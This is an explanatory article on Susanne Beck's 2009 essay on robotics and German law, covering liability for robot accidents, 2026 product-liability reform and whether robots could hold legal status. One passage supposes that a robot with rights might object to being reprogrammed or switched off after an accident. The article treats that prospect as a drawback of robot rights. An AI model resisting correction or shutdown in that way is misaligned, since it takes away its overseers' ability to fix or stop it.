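# Susanne Beck's 2009 article on the basic legal questions of robotics

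## The article, its author and the German debate in 2009

"Grundlegende Fragen zum rechtlichen Umgang mit der Robotik" ("Basic Questions on the Legal Treatment of Robotics") is an article by the German criminal lawyer Susanne Beck. The law journal *Juristische Rundschau* published it in issue 6 of 2009, beginning on page 225 (DOI 10.1515/juru.2009.225). It treats robots as a problem for existing law. Statutes on damages, crime and public safety developed around machines that do what their operators make them do. They are hard to apply to a machine that chooses its own actions, because when it injures someone it may be hard to say whose conduct caused the injury. Beck has since worked on questions that arise from this difficulty, including who is liable for a robot, what legal status a robot can have, and how far the law should regulate robotics.

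According to *Susanne Beck*, a biographical page from the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, Beck completed a doctorate on stem cell research and criminal law in 2006, worked for a time in Zhuhai, China, and was a research assistant in Würzburg from 2008 to 2012. The 2009 article dates from early in the Würzburg period. Since 2013 Beck has held a chair in criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and legal philosophy at the University of Hanover.

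### What Beck argued

The following account of the article's content is based on later authors who cite it, not on the article itself, and they cite only pages 226 and 227.

Severin Löffler, then a research assistant in Würzburg, gives the fullest report of the article in the engineering magazine MaschinenMarkt (2012). Löffler cites page 226 for the claim that neither German nor international law contained a special body of rules for robots. Löffler also cites that page for the claim that after a malfunction it is usually impossible to establish who was responsible for the decisive cause, or several causes turn out to have combined without misconduct by anyone. Löffler cites page 227 for the claim that general contract law applies when someone uses a robot to carry out a contract.

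Simmler and Zingg cite page 226 of Beck's article, along with two other works, in *Rechtliche Aspekte sozialer Roboter*, the legal chapter of a Swiss study of social robots (machines built to interact with people and to affect how they feel). They cite it for the view that the lack of a robot code does not put robots in a legal vacuum. Courts have to judge robots by conventional law, and lawyers have to make that law applicable to the new technology.

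This claim is fairly modest, because German statutes are abstract enough to cover things their drafters never saw. Section 823 of the Civil Code (BGB), for instance, requires anyone who wrongfully and carelessly injures another person to pay compensation, whatever device was involved. A judge with a robot case therefore knows which statutes to consult, but may find nobody who was careless, because faults are hard to trace. Most of the difficulty is in working out how to "make applicable" the existing law, and judging by these citations, Beck's article posed that task more than it completed it.

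Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, an article on criminal law and intelligent agents, cite page 226 of Beck's article as an example of a common usage in which "robot" means any intelligent or autonomous agent, including software. Beck explained this usage in a December 2010 lecture, *Brauchen wir ein Roboterrecht?* ("Do We Need a Robot Law?"). There the word covers every actor with artificial intelligence and excludes only machines that execute commands without any options to decide between. This definition includes a wheelchair that finds its own way and an assistant program on a telephone, but not a press that repeats one movement all day.

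Engineers usually define "robot" more narrowly. Yuan gives the standard definition in *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt*, a 2018 article on learning robots and crimes of negligence. A robot senses its physical surroundings, processes the data and acts physically on those surroundings. Pure software does not act physically, so Yuan uses "agents" as the common term for robots and software. Yuan found the word "robot" in German federal legislation only in annexes to statutes and regulations, one of them on foreign trade, so no one's liability depended on whether a device counted as a robot.

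Beck's broad definition leaves some cases unclear. Gleß and Weigend sort machines into those whose developer has fixed both the input and the processing (a pocket calculator), those that take in varied data through sensors but process it by unchangeable rules (an automatic lawn mower), and those that interpret data, react to it independently and store it for later decisions. The definition clearly excludes calculators and includes learning systems, but it isn't obvious whether it covers the lawn mower, which "chooses" where to turn only in the sense that its rules yield different results in different gardens. The term "artificial intelligence" doesn't help much either. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, cite page 226 of the 2009 article among the works showing that scholars have never agreed on what the term means.

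### Three fields of law

German lawyers divide the law into civil, criminal and public law. If robots fall under ordinary law, one accident can involve all three. The Universität Würzburg's *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010), a news item on a new research project, gives an example. An elderly man who has difficulty walking tells his robotic wheelchair to take him into town. On the way, the chair swerves around an obstacle and knocks down a cyclist, who suffers severe head injuries.

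Civil law governs relations among private persons and companies, and its main remedy here is money. The cyclist has no contract with anyone involved and so must rely on rules that don't require one. Wendt and Oberländer (2016), in *Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung bei selbstständig veränderlichen Systemen*, set out the two main grounds for a claim against a manufacturer. Under section 823 of the BGB, the manufacturer is liable if it was at fault, for example because it neglected a duty to design the product safely. Under the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG), a defect in the product is enough, regardless of fault. An injured person may rely on both at once. The rider, who presumably bought or hired the chair, may also have contractual claims.

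Criminal law concerns the state's power to punish. A prosecutor could investigate the rider, the programmer or someone at the manufacturer for negligent bodily injury under section 229 of the Criminal Code, or for negligent killing under section 222 had the cyclist died. Yuan explains that negligence is the charge that matters because existing offences already cover someone who deliberately uses a robot as a tool to hurt a person. The hard cases are those in which nobody intended the harm. A conviction does not in itself pay the cyclist's hospital bills. It also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the individual accused is guilty, so Beck, in the 2010 lecture, expected convictions over robot accidents to be rare.

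Public law regulates what authorities may do and what they may demand of citizens. Its particular strength is that officials can act before anyone is hurt, for example by requiring a permit for the wheelchair, restricting where it drives, or setting safety standards for workplaces and medical devices. Beck considers permit procedures a suitable way to reduce the risk to bystanders, within constitutional limits, since developers can invoke freedom of research and users their general freedom of action. Authorities also use robots themselves, and Beck mentions bomb disposal and the guarding of buildings. She objects that the rules on police equipment are written for tools under an officer's full control. Public law also covers data protection, which matters because, as Löffler points out, a robot that navigates by sensors inevitably collects information about the people around it.

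In 2010, insurers had no category for a vehicle that steers itself, so a Würzburg research group had to insure its self-steering wheelchair as a moped. Beck reports this in a footnote to the lecture.

The fields also affect each other. Wendt and Oberländer explain that public safety rules and technical standards help set the minimum level of safety a civil court will expect of a manufacturer. If no authority has set a standard for self-steering wheelchairs, the judge in the cyclist's lawsuit has less to measure the manufacturer against. This is a reason to consider all three fields together, and it affects what an article like Beck's could add in 2009.

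### The literature before 2009

People close to the subject described the field around 2010 as nearly empty. Eric Hilgendorf, who held the Würzburg chair where Beck worked, said in the Universität Würzburg news item of April 2010 that the discussion was "still at the very beginning". Löffler wrote two years later that legal scholars had hardly discussed robots at all. Both belonged to the Würzburg group, and Hilgendorf was presenting a newly funded project, so they may have overstated the gap. Gleß and Weigend, writing from Basel and Cologne, give a more specific account. They say that by 2014 civil lawyers had taken up liability for intelligent agents, while the debate in criminal law was just starting. The exception they name is a 2012 volume that Beck edited, *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("Beyond Human and Machine"). But the civil-law works they list date from 2012 and 2014, so they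 are little evidence of the state of the debate in 2009.

For that, the best guide is the footnotes of Beck's own lecture, and they show a field that was far from empty.

Contracts made by software had the longest series of studies. Under German law, a contract arises from declarations of will, which normally come from a person. When a program orders goods without anyone looking at the order, lawyers have to decide whether the program is a messenger carrying its user's declaration, a representative making one on the user's behalf, or a device that fills in a form the user has, in effect, signed blank. Thot published a book on electronic contracting in 2001, and Cornelius an article on contracts concluded by autonomous electronic agents in 2002. In 2004 Sester and Nitschke added the consumer's side, and Denk, Paul, Roßnagel and Schnellenbach-Held examined software agents in electronic public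 procurement. Wettig and Zehendner published an English-language analysis of human and electronic agents the same year, and Forster and Rieder still draw on it for the point that, under the BGB, only those who can hold rights and duties can make contracts. The typical harm in this literature is a bad bargain, and physical injury is hardly discussed.

A second group of works, closer to Beck's concerns, appeared shortly before her article. In 2007 the legal theorist Gunther Teubner compared electronic agents with great apes and observed that legislators and courts increasingly grant partial capacities, such as a bare power to represent someone, without full legal personhood. John's *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Liability for Artificial Intelligence"), also from 2007, considered, among other things, what would qualify a machine as a legal subject. Matthias's *Automaten als Träger von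 Rechten und Pflichten* ("Automata as Bearers of Rights and Duties") argued in 2008 for making the machine itself answerable. An older, more speculative work by the legal theorist Philipps, *Gibt es ein Recht auch für ein Volk von künstlichen Wesen*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and asked whether there could be law for a people of artificial beings that possess only understanding.

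The nearest predecessor is probably *Robotik*, a 2001 book on robotics and society by Christaller and colleagues. In the lecture, Beck cites it for the claims that the exact flaw behind a robot's mistake is almost impossible to find, that what robots do is hard to foresee and control, and that civil claims are therefore weak. Löffler credits Beck with the point that the cause can't be traced, but cites Christaller and colleagues for the doubt about whether the burden of proof in the ProdHaftG suits robots. The diagnosis at the centre of the German debate was thus eight years old when Beck's article appeared.

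The article's theses, at least those that later authors report, were not new, but there is a better case that its breadth was. Earlier legal works mostly dealt with one question each, whether contract, liability or personhood, and the book that ranged more widely was not written for lawyers alone. Beck's lecture, given about a year and a half after the article, covers civil, public and criminal law, then the status of robots and the limits of regulation. If the article had a similar plan, as its title suggests, it was one of the first attempts to present the whole subject to German lawyers in a general law journal, and an especially early one for criminal law. The citations are no evidence either way, since they concern terminology, causation, contract and the absence of special rules. Others later wrote similar surveys, among them Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, who discussed service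 robots in terms of administrative control, liability and the problem of autonomy.

### The Würzburg research centre

Less than a year after the article, the German Research Foundation (DFG) granted 200,000 euros for a project called "Robotik und Recht" ("Robotics and Law"). Hilgendorf and the roboticist Klaus Schilling had initiated it, and Beck worked on it. The group planned to spend three years studying which problems arise as robots become more independent and how legislators must respond. The project covered much more than wheelchairs. For example, brain pacemakers for Parkinson's disease increase the sex drive in some patients, and Beck asked in the Universität Würzburg item whether such a patient is legally responsible for a sexual assault. The main aim was to identify problems and start a discussion. Beck did not promise a catalogue of statutes, but a handbook of practical suggestions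 was a possible by-product.

The project went beyond its original plan. In *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, a volume for the tenth anniversary of the Würzburg research centre on robot law (Forschungsstelle RobotRecht), Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020) write that the DFG funding ran from 2010 to 2016 and trace the centre's beginnings to it. They call the centre the first of its kind in Germany at the time. About ten doctoral students at a time worked there under Hilgendorf's direction. They first studied liability and the approval of new machines, including a high-tech wheelchair in a European project, and soon also worked on automated driving, with partners such as Audi, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler.

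In 2012 Löffler wrote that the centre should help to keep legal hurdles from holding up technical progress, and spoke of a system of rules that all sides would accept. Beck and colleagues also want law that encourages innovation, but they want it to set limits on technical progress where necessary. This second aim matters because the centre works closely with manufacturers and so has an evident interest in the first.

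Hilgendorf and Beck also edit a book series with the publisher Nomos, again titled "Robotik und Recht". Its ninth volume, Gless and Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, contains chapters on robots and studies of how Roman law made slaveholders liable for their slaves. The anniversary book of 2020 is volume 20. Most of its chapters fall under civil law, criminal law and procedure. In her chapter, Beck asks whether social bots and purchased followers can amount to deception under the law of fraud.

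## Who is liable when a robot causes harm

Most liability rules in German law require a product defect or a careless act. Beck's 2010 lecture explains why either is hard to find when robots are involved. Researchers contribute the underlying findings, several firms supply parts, and programmers set the initial data and decision processes. Those processes then change with what the robot perceives and how people train it, and the user changes them further by rewarding some decisions and punishing others.

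Suppose a man who can hardly walk rides the Würzburg wheelchair through a pedestrian zone every day, either steering it himself or leaving it in automatic mode. He is impatient, so he rewards the chair when it slips through a narrow gap and overrides it when it waits. After six months it passes people more closely than it did when it was new. One afternoon it clips a woman, who falls and breaks her hip. Investigators find that a sensor from an outside supplier reacted a little late, that the software set no minimum distance from pedestrians, and that the rider had taught the chair to hurry. They can't tell which of these caused the accident.

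After an accident, it may be unclear whether the machine or the human was in control, so Beck thought a kind of "black box" necessary in practice to record this. This record would not settle who is responsible, though. An assistance system has little point if its user may not rely on it, but it also seems unfair that someone can send a dangerous machine among other people and shed all responsibility by switching on the automatic mode. The prevailing view in 2010 was that the user remained largely liable. In 2007, for example, the Munich local court decided against a driver who had hit a barrier that the rental car's parking aid failed to detect, because the driver should have looked.

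### Product liability

Under the Product Liability Act, the woman can claim against the manufacturer without showing that anyone there was careless. Beck objected that the Act does not fit a product that changes considerably through use. Beck read the second sentence of section 1(4) as placing the whole burden of proving a product harmless on the producer, which seemed unreasonable when so much was outside the producer's control.

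The statute as it stood in 2010 was more favourable to manufacturers than that. Under the first sentence of section 1(4), the injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer had to prove only that one of the exceptions in subsections 2 and 3 applied. Beck also misdescribed the exception in section 1(2) no. 2 as covering faults that did not arise from the manufacturer's misconduct. The exception applied, regardless of misconduct, if in the circumstances the product probably did not yet have the defect when the manufacturer put it into circulation.

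The tracing problem therefore affects the woman first, because she must show that the chair was defective. She need not show whether the sensor or the software failed, since the maker of the finished chair is liable for both. If she proves a defect, the manufacturer will reply that the chair was safe when it left the factory and that the rider made it unsafe. A good answer is that the chair had a design defect from the start if an impatient rider could train it to endanger pedestrians. The manufacturer's last resort would be section 1(2) no. 5, the exception for defects that nobody could have detected given the state of science and technology at the time of sale.

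Beck also saw a problem with the rider's own claims as a buyer. Someone who buys such an unpredictable machine arguably accepts the risk that it will go wrong, yet sales law protects the buyer as a consumer. Beck suggested that legislators might create a new type of contract for buying and using robots, while keeping the consumer's weaker position in mind.

### Fault and the keeper's liability

Section 823 of the Civil Code requires fault, so the woman has to show what somebody did wrong. She can argue that the rider taught the chair a bad habit and should have noticed the near misses. Case law helps her against the manufacturer. Since a 1968 judgment on contaminated poultry vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice has required a manufacturer whose defective product caused harm to prove that it was not at fault. Such judgments are the best argument that existing fault rules suffice, because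 they show courts adapting the rules of proof to products whose inner workings no victim could examine. Wendehorst's (2020) point that legal norms about machines address the people who make and operate them also supports this view. But Wendehorst adds that these people have given up some of their control over autonomous systems.

Jochen Hanisch, whose doctoral thesis on liability for automation Beck cites, thinks fault is the wrong basis for liability. In *Haftungskonzepte für Roboter* (2012), a talk on ways to design liability for robots, he argued that fault liability requires a human act and human fault, and that robot accidents typically involve neither. A court could treat the mere use of a robot as the fault, but that would in effect be strict liability without any limits.

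Beck considered a rule modelled on the liability of animal keepers. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, a person who keeps an animal must generally pay for the harm it does, whatever made the animal do it. Keepers of domestic animals that serve their occupation or livelihood can escape liability by showing that they took proper care. With such a rule for robots, the woman would only have to prove that the chair knocked her down, and the rider would pay. But a robot, unlike a dog, is programmed by people, and Beck objected that the rule could conceal the part that researchers and producers had played in the error. Legislators would still have to divide the liability among researcher, manufacturer, seller and user.

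Hanisch reasonably proposes that the operator pay first and then seek reimbursement from the others, while product liability stays as it is. This gives the victim one clear opponent, and the operator is the person who knows how the robot was working, trained it and has access to its memory. The operator would be liable only if the robot failed, whether in its hardware, software, training or execution of a task, and the failure was foreseeable. Comparing the robot's performance with a human's serves as a check. The operator could avoid liability by proving that the robot worked properly, and Hanisch asks whether the victim should be entitled to see the error memory and the training logs.

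German courts can't introduce keeper liability for robots themselves, because the law doesn't allow them to extend strict liability by analogy. The Road Traffic Act makes keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable, but it exempts vehicles that can go no faster than 20 kilometres an hour, which would include most wheelchairs. The same exemption has made it hard for people injured by electric scooters to get compensation. Hausding (2026), in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*, reported that the Bundestag would vote in July 2026 on a government bill to introduce keeper liability for the scooters. If legislators think scooters with human drivers need such a rule, they have at least as much reason to adopt one for self-steering wheelchairs.

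### Insurance

A claim against the rider is worth little if he cannot pay. Beck thought special insurance for robots might be an answer, replacing makeshift solutions like the Würzburg moped policy, but she doubted whether insurers would take on such unpredictable risks. She also pointed out that insurers often distinguish between simple and gross negligence when they decide how much to pay, which is hard to do when nobody knows what the researcher, the manufacturer or the user did wrong.

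This last worry matters less to the woman than to the rider. Insurers can reduce payments for gross negligence when a policyholder claims for damage to his own property, but under section 103 of the Insurance Contract Act, a liability insurer can refuse to pay for harm to others only if the policyholder caused it intentionally. The woman may still get nothing from the insurer, because liability insurance covers only what the insured person owes. If the rider did nothing wrong and no strict liability applies, the insurer owes nothing. Insurance therefore can't replace a decision about who is liable. A fund that pays regardless of liability could, but such funds usually form part of proposals to give the robot itself a legal status.

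### Negligence as a crime

To convict anyone of negligent bodily injury under section 229, the court must establish what care the accused owed, that the accused failed to take it, and that this failure caused the harm. In the wheelchair case, the programmer can say that the rider's training caused the accident, and the rider can say that a minimum distance in the software would have prevented it. If the court cannot exclude either account, it must acquit both. Criminal law has no equivalent to section 830 of the Civil Code, which makes several wrongdoers jointly liable when nobody can establish which of them caused the harm.

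Beck's forecast of few convictions is therefore plausible, but courts have upheld convictions before without knowing exactly what caused the harm. In its leather-spray judgment of 1990, the Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of company managers although nobody had identified the substance in the spray that made customers ill, because the trial court had ruled out other causes. That reasoning worked because many people had fallen ill after using the same product. If a chair has learned from one rider, there may be no similar chair to compare it with.

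Beck's most troubling case is an armed robot that guards a building and "decides" to shoot an intruder. If no one can be held responsible for the shot, the owner has in effect handed responsibility for a killing to a machine. Beck compared the robot to a spring gun, a weapon that fires when someone trips a wire. Lawyers generally hold that a person who sets up a spring gun decides at that moment to injure or kill the victim. But a robot has much more room for decision than a spring gun and may shoot because of faulty programming or false information received later, so Beck hesitated to blame the owner automatically.

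The comparison holds for the shots the owner wanted. Gleß and Weigend treat someone who deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime as the direct perpetrator, however intelligent the machine is. They say the same of someone who knows that the machine may cause a particular harm and accepts this. An owner who arms a robot against burglars therefore can't blame the robot for shooting one. If the robot shoots a postman it has misidentified as a burglar, and the owner hadn't reckoned with this, the comparison no longer holds and the owner can be liable only for negligence. The comparison doesn't help with the wheelchair, since the rider didn't want anyone to get hurt.

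### Unpredictability as an excuse

Even if the prosecutor can prove causation, the manufacturer will say that no one could have foreseen what this chair would learn from this rider. Gleß and Weigend note that this argument allows two opposite conclusions. Either the people behind a learning machine are never negligent, because they could not foresee its particular actions, or they must expect anything, so every kind of harm was foreseeable. They reject the first conclusion, since a zoo director who releases a tiger can't excuse himself to a bitten passer-by by saying that wild animals are unpredictable.

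The tiger example shows that ignorance of the details is no defence when the general danger is obvious. The analogy is limited, though, because the zoo director should not have opened the cage, whereas selling wheelchairs is lawful and useful. Negligence also requires a breach of the duty of care, and here Gleß and Weigend are much more lenient. Manufacturers must test their products to the current state of science and technology, monitor how they perform after sale, and warn customers or recall products when problems appear. If the law also required them to exclude every foreseeable injury, they could not sell some learning machines at all. Gleß and Weigend argue that a society that wants the benefits of these machines should not use criminal law to put the whole remaining risk on the people who supply them.

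How much risk is acceptable depends on the benefit. Gleß and Weigend would allow a well-tested self-driving car onto the market even if it had stopped unexpectedly in a few rare situations, but would give less leeway to toys or combat drones. A wheelchair that restores a disabled man's mobility would probably be given more leeway too. Its manufacturer might go unpunished for the first accident of this kind, but not if it kept selling the chairs unchanged after receiving reports that they were learning to brush past pedestrians.

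Gleß and Weigend also argue, less convincingly, that once robots are commonplace, harm from them could count as part of the general risk of life, like a branch that falls on someone walking through a forest in a storm. In 2014 they thought this already true of search engines but not yet of machines on the street. But someone who walks in the woods during a storm has some choice about the risk, whereas the woman was only out shopping. Selling a great many robots would also protect manufacturers, whether or not the robots were safe. Gleß and Weigend reduce these problems by arguing that avoidable errors in design and programming should still be punished.

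In civil law, a robot's unpredictability is a reason for liability. Hanisch describes strict liability as the counterpart of permitting a new technology, since someone may take the risk but has to pay for any resulting harm. Gleß and Weigend also mention insurance and strict civil liability as options where criminal liability is limited. It seems right to separate civil from criminal liability. Whoever puts a learning machine among strangers takes the risk that it will behave unexpectedly and can fairly bear the cost, but deserves punishment only for neglecting available precautions.

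### Responsibility spread over many people

Beck's later work moves towards a similar result for criminal law, with more doubt about whether the individual still counts as the author of the harm. In *ロボット工学と法* ("Robotics and Law"), a lecture given in Japan, Beck (2016) considered closing the gap by holding programmers and manufacturers broadly responsible, but asked who would still do the work if people could be punished whether or not they had made a specific mistake. Making the user answer for everything is no better. A tired driver may let an automated car take over because it will make fewer mistakes, and a man may buy a self-steering chair because he finds steering difficult. If they must stay as alert as before, there is no point in having the machines. Beck concluded that society has to discuss which risks it will permit for which benefits, and that it may have to accept cases in which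 nobody is criminally responsible.

In slides on robots in medicine, Beck (2018) asked whether there might sometimes be an obligation to use them. If so, a hospital could be accused of negligence for not using a robot.

Beck makes the argument most fully in a 2020 article, *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*, on how digital technology spreads criminal responsibility across many people. She describes a taxi driver who watches a film while the car drives itself. Sunlight on a white lorry blinds the sensors, which the programmer had not anticipated. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and seriously injures a pedestrian. An authority had tested the car, and its keeper was someone other than the driver. Prosecutors usually pick one or two people from such a group, partly based on what they can prove, and Beck wants lawyers to examine that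 choice critically.

A court may attribute an injury to a person only if it is in some sense that person's work. Beck doubts that an injury is a person's work when that person nominally supervises a machine but has no realistic chance to intervene. Drivers who merely monitor a car, for example, need an estimated 6 to 26 seconds to take over. Beck proposes that the harder it is, psychologically and physically, for a person to decide against the machine, the less a court should attribute the result to that person. Gleß and Weigend are stricter. They would let prosecutors charge a negligent human even if robots one day formed a will of their own, as long as nobody can punish the robot, because otherwise no one would answer for even the gravest injuries.

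Beck distinguishes between abstract and concrete foreseeability in negligence. Self-driving cars will certainly kill someone eventually, but nobody can predict the particular accident. If abstract foreseeability were enough, almost everyone who builds or uses such systems would risk prosecution. Beck would therefore also consider how likely, serious and specific the danger was. The permitted risk should depend on who benefits, how far the people involved can control the system, and whether they have used every means of reducing the danger. It should be lower for bystanders, such as the woman in the pedestrian zone, than for people who chose to deal with the machine, such as the rider.

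The sliding scale could reward bad design, because users are responsible for less when the manufacturer leaves them less time to intervene. This is tolerable only if the manufacturer is then responsible for more, but in a large company it may again be impossible to identify which individual was careless. Several countries punish companies themselves, but Germany does not. Weigend later discusses corporate criminal responsibility for robots in *Forms of Robot Liability*.

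### The law at the end of 2026

Civil law has changed more than criminal law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, came into force in December 2024. According to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, the Bundestag passed the German act implementing it in October 2026. The new act applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old act, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed. Two identical wheelchairs could therefore fall under different rules for years, depending on when each came onto the market.

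For the newer chair, the directive deals with much of what Beck complained about. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. The woman must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce responded to the disclosure rules by calling for procedural fairness to be preserved.

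The manufacturer also can no longer rely fully on the defence that the defect arose later. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. It is still debatable whether behaviour the chair learned from its rider is within the manufacturer's control.

These rules do not help the woman against the rider, who is not a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including claims against users, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Her claim against the rider therefore still depends on section 823, as it would have in 2010.

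Since 2017, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act has required something close to Beck's black box in vehicles with highly or fully automated driving functions. These vehicles must store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. The section does not cover wheelchairs, and the stored data record who was steering but not why the machine steered as it did. To find that out, the woman would need something like Hanisch's training logs. If the manufacturer had kept such logs, a court could order it to hand them over under the new act.

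## Whether a robot can have a legal status of its own

Every claim discussed so far needs a person or a company as the defendant. If the woman in the pedestrian zone can't find such a defendant, the robot itself might owe her the money, as Matthias proposed in 2008. But under German law a robot is a thing, and a thing can't owe anything, so legislators would first have to give it a legal status.

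In the 2010 lecture, Beck considers it too vague to ask what status a robot has, because the law can grant some rights or duties without others. A company can own land and sue its debtors, but it can't marry. An unborn child can inherit, provided it is later born alive, but has no duties. Animal welfare law protects dogs, but they can't own anything. Beck therefore wants lawyers to ask about a particular right or duty, such as whether a robot can owe damages or receive an official notice. She limits the lecture to the legal question, which she separates from how people treat robots and what robots deserve morally.

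### From tool to legal equal

Beck's options for a robot's legal status range from mere tool to full equality with humans. Contract law offers two roles in between, messenger and representative, both familiar from the debate on software contracts. The law could also protect robots indirectly, as it does animals, by restricting what people may do to them without giving them claims of their own. Legislators could go further and grant robots selected rights, duties or both.

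In 2010 German courts treated robots as tools except where software concluded contracts, and Beck found the case law on those contracts inconsistent. The Federal Court of Justice let a party rescind a declaration that software had transmitted wrongly, but not one based on a software miscalculation. Forster and Rieder explain why an autonomous program fits neither the role of messenger nor that of representative. A messenger carries someone else's declaration, whereas the program produces its own. A representative who exceeds the agreed powers is liable to the other party under section 179 of the Civil Code, but a program has no money to pay.

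Beck rules out full equality for robots because the German constitution, the Basic Law, centres on human dignity. Some commentators hold that only humans can be legal subjects, which would leave robots with indirect protection at most. Beck thinks the constitution permits selected rights and duties for robots, and Forster and Rieder have a good argument for this. The Federal Constitutional Court usually justifies the basic rights of companies by pointing to the people behind them, but it has also recognised such rights for foundations, which have assets and a purpose but no members. Because foundations still have human boards, the comparison supports only the claim that the constitution permits a limited status for robots, and doesn't show that such a status would work in practice.

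### What it takes to have a duty

Legislators can declare that robots have duties, but Beck asks whether the word "duty" would still mean anything. She starts from Kant's definition of duty as the necessity of acting out of respect for the law. Nobody would say that a dog has a duty when it avoids doing something because it remembers being punished. Someone with a duty has to understand the rule as a rule, so programming a machine to comply is not enough. Beck requires a degree of self-perception and the ability to see a situation in terms of what one ought to do, but not human emotion. Other members of society must also regard the robot as feeling bound by the law, which they did not in 2010.

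Beck takes a further condition from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a duty must be able to conflict with what its bearer wants. A robot that merely weighs advantages, drawbacks and norms, without caring which option it chooses, has no wishes that a duty could conflict with. Beck calls such a robot a "decision automaton", which can work well or badly but can't breach a duty.

Matthias sets five requirements:

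- The agent has intentions. It can want, strive for, fear and avoid things, and it makes plans accordingly.
- It responds to reasons and changes its behaviour when they are convincing.
- It has second-order wishes, which means that it can choose what to wish for.
- Those wishes are sane, in that comparable agents would have similar ones in the same situation.
- It distinguishes consequences that it intends from those that it merely foresees.

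John names three criteria, self-awareness, social competence and legal expediency, and does not require all of them at once.

The Würzburg wheelchair would fail Matthias's test because it can't choose what to wish for, although it changes its behaviour when the rider rewards it. It might pass John's test if legal expediency alone is enough. Beck thought robots would probably meet such criteria in future, but she did not choose between the lists.

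A limited company has legal duties even though it perceives nothing and so doesn't meet these requirements itself. Wendehorst points out in the 2020 article *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* ("Is the Robot Liable?") that the humans who act for the company can understand what the law requires of it. A robot with its own duties would have no such person unless legislators appointed one.

Somebody would also have to enforce a robot's duties. Beck suggests that a robot could pay damages from wages or insurance, or work off the debt. For criminal or similar wrongs, she mentions sanctions and reprogramming. She adds that a robot that must answer for its conduct should have at least some procedural rights, and that legislators can't impose duties that a machine can't fulfil.

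### Rights and the problem of proof

Beck argued that an entity can have rights only if it has something that others can injure and can perceive the injury. She expected future robots to perceive themselves and their place in the world, at least rationally. They might then understand an insult, or notice that people treated them as second-class.

Such rights would have drawbacks. After the accident in the pedestrian zone, the manufacturer would want to reprogram the wheelchair or switch it off, and a chair with rights might be entitled to object. Rights could also hinder research and the ordinary use of robots. Beck mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that even trying to build such beings is questionable, because the first generation would presumably have no rights and suffer discrimination. The constitutional principle of equal treatment, however, could support some rights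 for entities that resemble humans in certain respects. Beck considers it possible but not necessary for legislators to add a paragraph to Article 19 of the Basic Law, which already extends basic rights to companies as far as those rights suit them.

All these criteria come from observing humans, and Beck warns that an analogy from humans to machines can only approximate the truth. Most of the criteria also concern inner properties that nobody can prove. People assume that other humans have these properties because they know them from their own experience, but that gives them no basis for assuming the same of a machine. A robot's statement that it perceives itself and responds to reasons proves little, because a programmer can make almost any machine produce it.

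Beck proposes testing a robot as thoroughly as possible and then giving it the benefit of the doubt. If plausible tests produce plausible signs of a property, lawyers should assume that the robot has it, especially when deciding about rights. This makes it easier to deal with non-human entities and ensures that nobody inflicts needless suffering on a being that can suffer. The rule is sensible for suffering, where overlooking a real capacity could be worse than assuming one that isn't there. It is riskier for duties, because if a court wrongly assumes that a wheelchair can bear responsibility, the people who built it may escape some of their own.

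### The electronic person

Beck largely avoids the problem of proof in *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("Sense and Nonsense of Questions of Status"), the undated slides of a talk. She also published a chapter with almost the same title in *Robotik und Gesetzgebung* (2013), a collection of papers from a May 2012 conference in Bielefeld.

Beck considers whether it is useful to ask about a robot's legal status at all. The question lets lawyers apply existing rules by analogy, but they may also force human categories onto machines and rely on intuitions from science fiction. Separate rules for each problem would be more precise, but there would be a great many of them and no overall concept. As a compromise, Beck proposes that legislators set a status for machines because it is useful, without having to establish whether a machine feels bound by the law. In her view, they should use human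 concepts such as guilt and autonomy only where they can't avoid them, and otherwise use more neutral ones such as liability.

The status she has in mind is the electronic person:

1. The programmer, manufacturer, seller and user pay into a fund for the robot. The robot may also earn a "wage".
2. The robot goes into a public register similar to the commercial register for companies. In the 2010 lecture, Beck suggested giving each robot an electronic signature, through which others could find out its insurance cover or liability limit, its abilities and its degree of autonomy.
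3. The robot takes part in legal dealings in its own name and, within that area, has rights and is itself liable.
4. If it causes damage, the victim receives compensation from the fund without having to show who made the mistake.
5. If someone can prove that one of the people involved made an error, the victim can still claim against that person.

Beck does not say in the slides how large the fund should be or who must refill it, and these details matter most to victims.

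### When the damage exceeds the fund

Suppose the cyclist in the Würzburg example needs lifelong care after the collision with the wheelchair, and the damage comes to 900,000 euros (all figures here are invented). The manufacturer has paid 120,000 euros into the wheelchair's fund, the programmer 40,000, and the seller and the rider 20,000 each. The fund pays out its full 200,000 euros, which leaves the cyclist 700,000 euros short.

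If an expert can show that the programmer made a mistake, the cyclist can claim the rest from the programmer, who may not be able to pay. If nobody can prove an error, which is the situation the fund is meant for, the cyclist bears the remaining loss. This is still better than existing law, which gives nothing to a victim who can prove neither fault nor a defect. But the fund is then empty and cannot compensate the next person the chair knocks down.

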